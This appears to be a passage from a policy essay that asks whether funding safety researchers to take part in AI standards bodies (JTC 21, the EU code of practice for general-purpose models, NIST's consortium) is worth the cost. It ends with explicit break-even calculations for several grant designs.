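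O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung renewed the call on the same forum in *How technical safety standards could promote TAI safety*, written while the AI Act was still a proposal. (TAI, or transformative AI, is AI powerful enough to change society profoundly.) They describe how a safety practice often becomes law in the United States. Industry experts converge on the practice, a private standards body writes it down, legislators refer to the standard, and bodies such as ISO try to align it with other countries' standards. In the EU, the law often comes first and the standard fills in the details. Either way, legislators are likely to overlook a good practice that nobody has put into usable form.

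They want the safety community to learn the standards system before it has much safety content to propose, because standards bodies work slowly and a new one would take several years to build. They suggest joining existing committees, turning emerging practices into standards, and studying whether transformative AI needs its own standards body.

They were less sure about who should do the work. In a footnote they warned that safety researchers' time is very valuable and that researchers "should not reallocate it lightly". Cihon agreed in a comment under the post. He wanted AI labs to copy large companies, which employ dedicated staff to follow the standards bodies. To avoid overburdening researchers, the staff might invite one to a single meeting or pass a draft around inside the company for comments. Cihon thought individuals could do the same for the wider safety community, as Tony Barrett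 had done with NIST, the American government agency for measurement and standards.

### Whether the standards reach dangerous systems

Cihon also gave one of the best reasons to doubt the first premise. Standards usually spread good practice from the leading developers to everyone else, so it is hard to influence the leaders through them. Standards therefore help much less if the danger comes from the most capable models than if it comes from careless companies behind the leaders.

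More recent interviews support his doubt. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, interviewed 50 people who write standards, adopt them or work for competing institutions. Their case study was bias in large language models, and they don't claim that it represents every AI risk. The interviewees reported that few companies had adopted the international AI standards and that several developers of advanced AI, including OpenAI, were largely absent from the formal bodies. Phone makers need common standards because their phones have to work with other companies' networks, but a language model works without them.

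The AI Act gives companies a stronger reason to follow JTC 21's standards, but those standards cover high-risk uses, such as recruitment software built on a large model. They do not specify how the model's developer should stop the model from helping someone make a weapon.

That could change. The code of practice for general-purpose models is a stopgap until European standards for them arrive, in August 2027 or later according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees thought newcomers need more than 18 months to become comfortable in standards work, so someone who wants to help write those standards has reason to start now. Some developers have also begun to use international standards voluntarily. Roberts and Ziosi cite Anthropic's use of ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that the Commission found unsuitable for the Act.

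The first premise therefore depends on what a funder means by "dangerous." It holds for a funder who worries about unsafe AI in hospitals and power grids. A funder who worries mainly about the most capable models would be paying for a position that may become useful later.

### The code of practice

For those models, the EU has already produced a code of practice. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the legislature added it because formal standards work didn't suit the Act's short timetable.

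The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, invited participants on 30 July 2024. Nearly 1,000 people joined the online kick-off on 30 September, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They worked in one or more of four groups, three of which dealt with assessing, reducing and managing the most serious risks. Chairs and vice-chairs wrote a draft, participants commented at a meeting or in writing within two weeks, and the chairs revised it. The code came out on 10 July 2025, after three rounds of consultation. The Commission and the member states' AI Board have since confirmed it as adequate, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

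The code was also late, as the AI Office had hoped to finish it in April 2025, but it took just over 11 months from invitation to publication. EN 18286 took about 38 months from the Commission's request to its adoption, which Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, dates to 12 July 2026.

The bigger difference for a safety researcher is who leads the drafting. In JTC 21, a company employee can edit a standard that the company will have to follow. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) reserved the chairs' posts for academics and other independent experts with no financial interest that could affect their judgment. Thirteen experts led the drafting, and the European Commission counts more than 1,400 participants and 1,600 written submissions.

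Companies still had privileged access, because model providers got their own workshops with the chairs. A commentary from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, complained that the providers made up only about 4% of participants and deserved a more prominent role. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, a June 2025 article by Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati, argued that the providers had too much access.

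Taking part cost an academic very little money. All meetings were online. Researchers anywhere in the world could apply without going through a national body if they could show relevant expertise. They took part as individuals, so two colleagues at one university could disagree. A nonprofit with relevant expertise could also apply, though it had to be in the EU's register of lobbying organisations. The AI Office published the drafts, so a participant could quote a weak clause in an article straight away.

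The work was unpaid, however, even for the chairs, who did it on their university's time or their own. If each round of reading a draft, attending the meeting and writing comments took 15 hours, three rounds in one working group took 45 hours, worth €2,700 at the €60 an hour used earlier. A chair who worked one day a week for the 40 weeks between the kick-off and publication would have given 320 hours, worth €19,200. These hours are guesses, but the AI Office warned applicants to expect weekly work and intensive periods.

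The code is voluntary, and Meta rejected it within days of publication. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that both the code and the high-risk standards leave companies considerable discretion over how they comply. Still, the code directly addresses the developers a safety funder is most likely to worry about, and the Commission said it would enforce their legal obligations with fines from August 2026. The AI Office has promised to review the code at least every two years. Paying for independent experts' time in the next review would cost a funder a small fraction of a committee participant's salary.

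### NIST's consortium

American researchers can also work through a consortium for AI safety that NIST formed in 2023, which more than 280 organisations joined. In a notice of 29 May 2026, NIST (2026) removed "safety" from the consortium's name, revised its research scope and invited new members. The group now works on ways of measuring and testing AI to promote its development and use. A proposal about catastrophic risk may therefore be less welcome than in 2023, but a proposal for a better test should still fit.

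Only organisations can join. An applicant has to describe the expertise, data or models it can offer, and normally signs a cooperative research agreement with NIST. A university's lawyers will want to read the agreement, and an applicant should ask about fees. NIST accepts applications continuously and expects to review them about twice a year.

NIST (2024), for example, revised its plan for global engagement on AI standards after receiving 57 public comments and discussing the draft with the consortium. Anyone could comment, but consortium members could argue their point in a discussion too. NIST has also begun writing "zero drafts", early texts that a standards body can take up, and a researcher can contribute to these without joining an ISO committee.

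| | JTC 21 | Code of practice | NIST consortium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | High-risk uses of AI | General-purpose models | Measuring and testing AI |
| Drafters | Working groups, often with company editors | 13 independent experts | NIST and its members |
| Time taken | 38 months for EN 18286 | 11 months | Continuing |
| An academic's way in | Usually a national body | Individual application | The university's membership |
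| An academic's time | 216 hours for one standard, on the middle estimate | Perhaps 45 hours | Depends on the project |
| Legal effect | Presumption of conformity | A recognised way to show compliance | None directly |

### What is ready to write down

A seat on a standards committee is worth little if the researcher who holds it has nothing to propose. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) called safety standards for the most capable models "nascent" and said the field lacked a comprehensive set of evaluation methods. Three years later, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) still listed many unsolved problems in managing these models' risks. Twenty-nine researchers wrote it, including some who work on standards, such as James Gealy of SaferAI. The people best placed to write safety content into a standard evidently think the science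 is unfinished.

Roberts and Ziosi conclude that ISO and similar formal bodies should write general standards on well-established problems and avoid "leading-edge" ones. AI safety institutes and industry consortia, which work faster, would supply the detailed tests. ISO standards take 18 to 36 months to write, and ISO and IEC typically revise them every five years. A weak test for dangerous capabilities could therefore stay in a standard long after better tests appear, and companies could truthfully claim to have passed it.

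Not everything in AI safety is at the leading edge, though. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) reports that the topics NIST considered ready and urgent included shared practices for testing and evaluation, and plans for responding to incidents. NIST thought techniques for interpreting a model's inner workings needed more scientific work first. A safety researcher can already propose that companies keep an incident plan, or run 299 error-free test cases before claiming an error rate below 1%. Roberts and Ziosi's division of labour allows for such requirements.

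The second half of the premise, that the committee would probably omit the content without help, is harder to defend because company experts know basic statistics and already write incident plans. Safety researchers can probably add the most by proposing requirements that are well understood but expensive to meet, since company experts have the least reason to propose those.

Cihon suggested regularly surveying experts on which safety practices are mature and which deserve priority. Such a survey would cost far less than a year of committee work and would give participants a list to bring to meetings. If the list were short, a funder could save the participant's salary or spend it on the missing research.

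### Whether one more participant helps

No published account identifies a requirement in an AI Act standard that a safety researcher added, and the evidence from other standards supports modest hopes at best. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described people funded by Big Tech who spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. A participant working 40 hours a week would reduce that gap from 16:1 to 2:1. The 80-hour figure is surely loose, and a company may send several people, but a full-time expert can at least read the drafts and attend every meeting.

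New participants can also make a committee less effective. Some interviewees said that efforts to include more people had slowed the process, because some newcomers attended irregularly and reopened questions the group had nearly agreed on, while others misunderstood the procedure. This is a good reason not to pay twenty researchers to attend occasionally, but it hardly counts against paying one person to attend for years.

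CEN-CENELEC left the most delayed drafts to experts who were already active, so a person hired today has little chance of influencing the first editions. They would have a better chance with the second editions and any standards for general-purpose models.

### What money can and cannot buy

Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees asked for "small, focused, and continued grants" for academics and people from the Global South, and could name few examples of such grants. This supports the fourth premise, as does the High-Level Forum survey, but both the interviewees and the survey respondents include people who might receive the money.

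A salary mainly gives participants time for standards work, though it also covers their fees and travel. It solves the problem of credit for people hired specifically to write standards, because their employers can judge them on that work. A professor on the same grant would still need a promotion committee to value the work. Roberts and Ziosi suggest that standards bodies could credit academics' contributions much as journals credit citations, which would cost the funder nothing.

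Finding someone to hire may be easier than it sounds. Gealy spent fifteen years in the American and European space industries before he turned to AI standards, according to his profile on OECD.AI. Someone who already knows how engineers document and test a dangerous system can learn about AI from safety researchers more easily than the researchers can learn committee work in their spare time.

Larger grants won't remove every barrier. A funder can't buy the rights of an Annex III organisation, or permission to show a confidential draft to an outside statistician. Money also can't shorten the 18 months of learning by much, though better training might help. The interviewees rarely mentioned the standards bodies' existing courses as useful for learning how the institutions work.

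The fourth premise is therefore mostly true for full-time specialists who can join through a national body, but only partly true for university researchers, because universities would also have to change what they reward.

### Other uses of the same money and people

Funding a participant could improve a standard and still be a poor use of a safety budget. In the comments on Cihon's forum post, one reader asked for examples of international technical standards that had prevented harm at a reasonable cost. Another suggested energy efficiency standards, which they had worked on. Nobody in the exchange gave a cost-effectiveness figure, and Cihon later called measuring the effect of standards work "itself a challenging question".

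Funders have not said much either. Good Ventures lists its $200,000 grant to the AI Standards Lab under potential risks from advanced AI, but does not explain why the grant was a better choice than, for example, two more years of research on model evaluations.

Governments could do some of the work instead. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* argues that the institutes combine technical expertise with official standing, which makes them well suited to international standards work. They also run evaluations, so they have something to propose. If an institute sent staff to SC 42, a private funder could spend its money elsewhere. But the institutes played a limited part in standards in 2024, and a year later Roberts and Ziosi still thought the institutes' ties to the standards bodies looked weak. Government staff also follow government priorities, which can change after an election.

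Independent experts can advise regulators too. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Act's Advisory Forum met on 16 November and elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe as one of its two chairs, to represent non-commercial views. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an academic who studies AI risk, chairs the Act's Scientific Panel. At the forum's meeting, the AI Office presented a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. For someone worried about the most capable models, an hour spent advising the AI Office may well achieve more than an hour in JTC 21.

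Hiring dedicated standards staff, as Cihon proposes, would address much of the concern about researchers' time, but their salaries would still use money that could pay for researchers.

### A break-even calculation

Let C be the yearly cost of a participant, p the chance in a year that they change a clause that matters, V the value of that change and W the value of the work they give up. Funding the participant pays if

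pV > C + W.

The first two premises determine V, because a change is worth little if the standard doesn't reach dangerous systems or if there is no mature safety content to put in it. The third is about p, the fourth is about whether spending C raises p, and the fifth is the inequality itself.

C is the only number here with much evidence behind it. A year of full-time work in Germany costs €96,000 on the earlier assumptions. DIN's fee for three to five seats adds €2,700 and three plenaries add €7,000, for a total of roughly €106,000.

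The other numbers are invented. Suppose a stronger testing clause would prevent €5 million of harm across the EU, and W is €50,000 for a specialist from another industry and €300,000 for an experienced safety researcher. W is the value of the person's other work minus its salary cost, since that job would have required a salary too. In the table, p varies tenfold.

| | p = 1% | p = 3% | p = 10% |
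|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain, pV | €50,000 | €150,000 | €500,000 |
| Net result for the specialist (C + W = €156,000) | −€106,000 | −€6,000 | +€344,000 |
| Net result for the safety researcher (C + W = €406,000) | −€356,000 | −€256,000 | +€94,000 |

The specialist breaks even when the chance of changing the text (p) is about 3.1%, and the researcher at 8.1%. Raising p from 1% to 10% adds €450,000 to the result. Hiring the specialist instead of the researcher saves €250,000, while free seats and free travel together would save less than €10,000. The result therefore depends mainly on p and the value of the change (V). Because the two are multiplied together, a tenfold error in either has the same effect.

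A funder who values safety highly enough to choose an enormous V should also put a much higher value on the research the person gives up. W then rises with V, and the comparison is about as close as before. For example, a funder could value the clause at €5 billion because it might help to prevent a catastrophe. The researcher would then break even at a chance of 0.008%, but only if W stayed the same.

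The 18 months of learning make short grants look bad. If the specialist has no influence until those months are over, a two-year grant leaves six months to earn back €312,000, which requires p to reach a yearly rate of 12.5%. A five-year grant leaves 3.5 years to earn back €780,000, which requires only 4.5%. Assuming no influence during the learning period is too harsh, because a newcomer can have a good idea in the first month. Even so, a funder who would only consider a two-year grant should probably choose another project.

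Funders would also learn little about p from one grant. A participant with a 3% chance each year of changing something important has an 86% chance of changing nothing important in five years. With a 10% chance each year, the chance of changing nothing important is still 59%. Five years without a success would be only about one and a half times as likely at 3% as at 10%. Funders would learn more by collecting proposals and outcomes from many participants, including those whom companies pay.

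### Four ways to spend the money

The table applies the same invented values to four designs. It uses the specialist for the full-time post and the researcher's value for the other safety experts' time. The break-even chance accounts for costs to employers and to other safety work as well as what the funder pays.

| Design | Yearly cost to the funder | Hours paid for | Break-even chance | Barriers it removes |
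|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment of fees alone | €1,350 | 0 | 0.24% | The fee |
| Teaching relief for one professor | €7,200 | 120 | 0.14% | Part of the shortage of time |
| Full-time participant | €106,000 | 1,600 | 3.1% | Time, fees, travel and lack of credit |
| Shared participant with on-call researchers | €118,000 | 1,800 | 4.1% | The same, plus gaps in expertise |

A grant that pays only the fee does not cover the researcher's time. A person who follows one standard spends about 43 hours on it in an average year, which costs the employer €2,600 and displaces safety work worth another €8,100. The grant suits nonprofit staff who already have the hours, but it does not help a German professor at a public university, who is exempt from the fee. For the price of the full-time post, a funder could pay the fees of 78 people, but this would not free any of their time.

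Teaching relief has the lowest break-even chance because the professor gives up a course instead of research. It is better value than the full-time post if the professor achieves more than about 5% of what the full-time participant would. That seems plausible for a statistician who wants to fix one clause, but less plausible for one who hopes to lead a project. The professor would still have no travel money.

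A full-time participant can attend everything and build the standing that part-time members lack. But one person then has to cover statistics, security and law, and the employer loses its place in the committee's work if that person resigns.

In the shared design, which is closest to what Cihon proposed, several nonprofits pay for one specialist, and five researchers each promise 40 hours a year, or €12,000 in total. If four organisations split the cost, each pays about €29,500. To justify its cost, including the research they give up, the researchers' advice has to raise the chance of success by about a third. One good correction to a testing clause might raise it that much.

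Confidentiality is the main obstacle, because the shared participant is not allowed to send drafts to researchers outside the committee. The funder would first have to get all five onto the mirror committee, which in Germany would add at most €6,750 a year in seat fees. The funder should settle this with the national body before hiring anyone.
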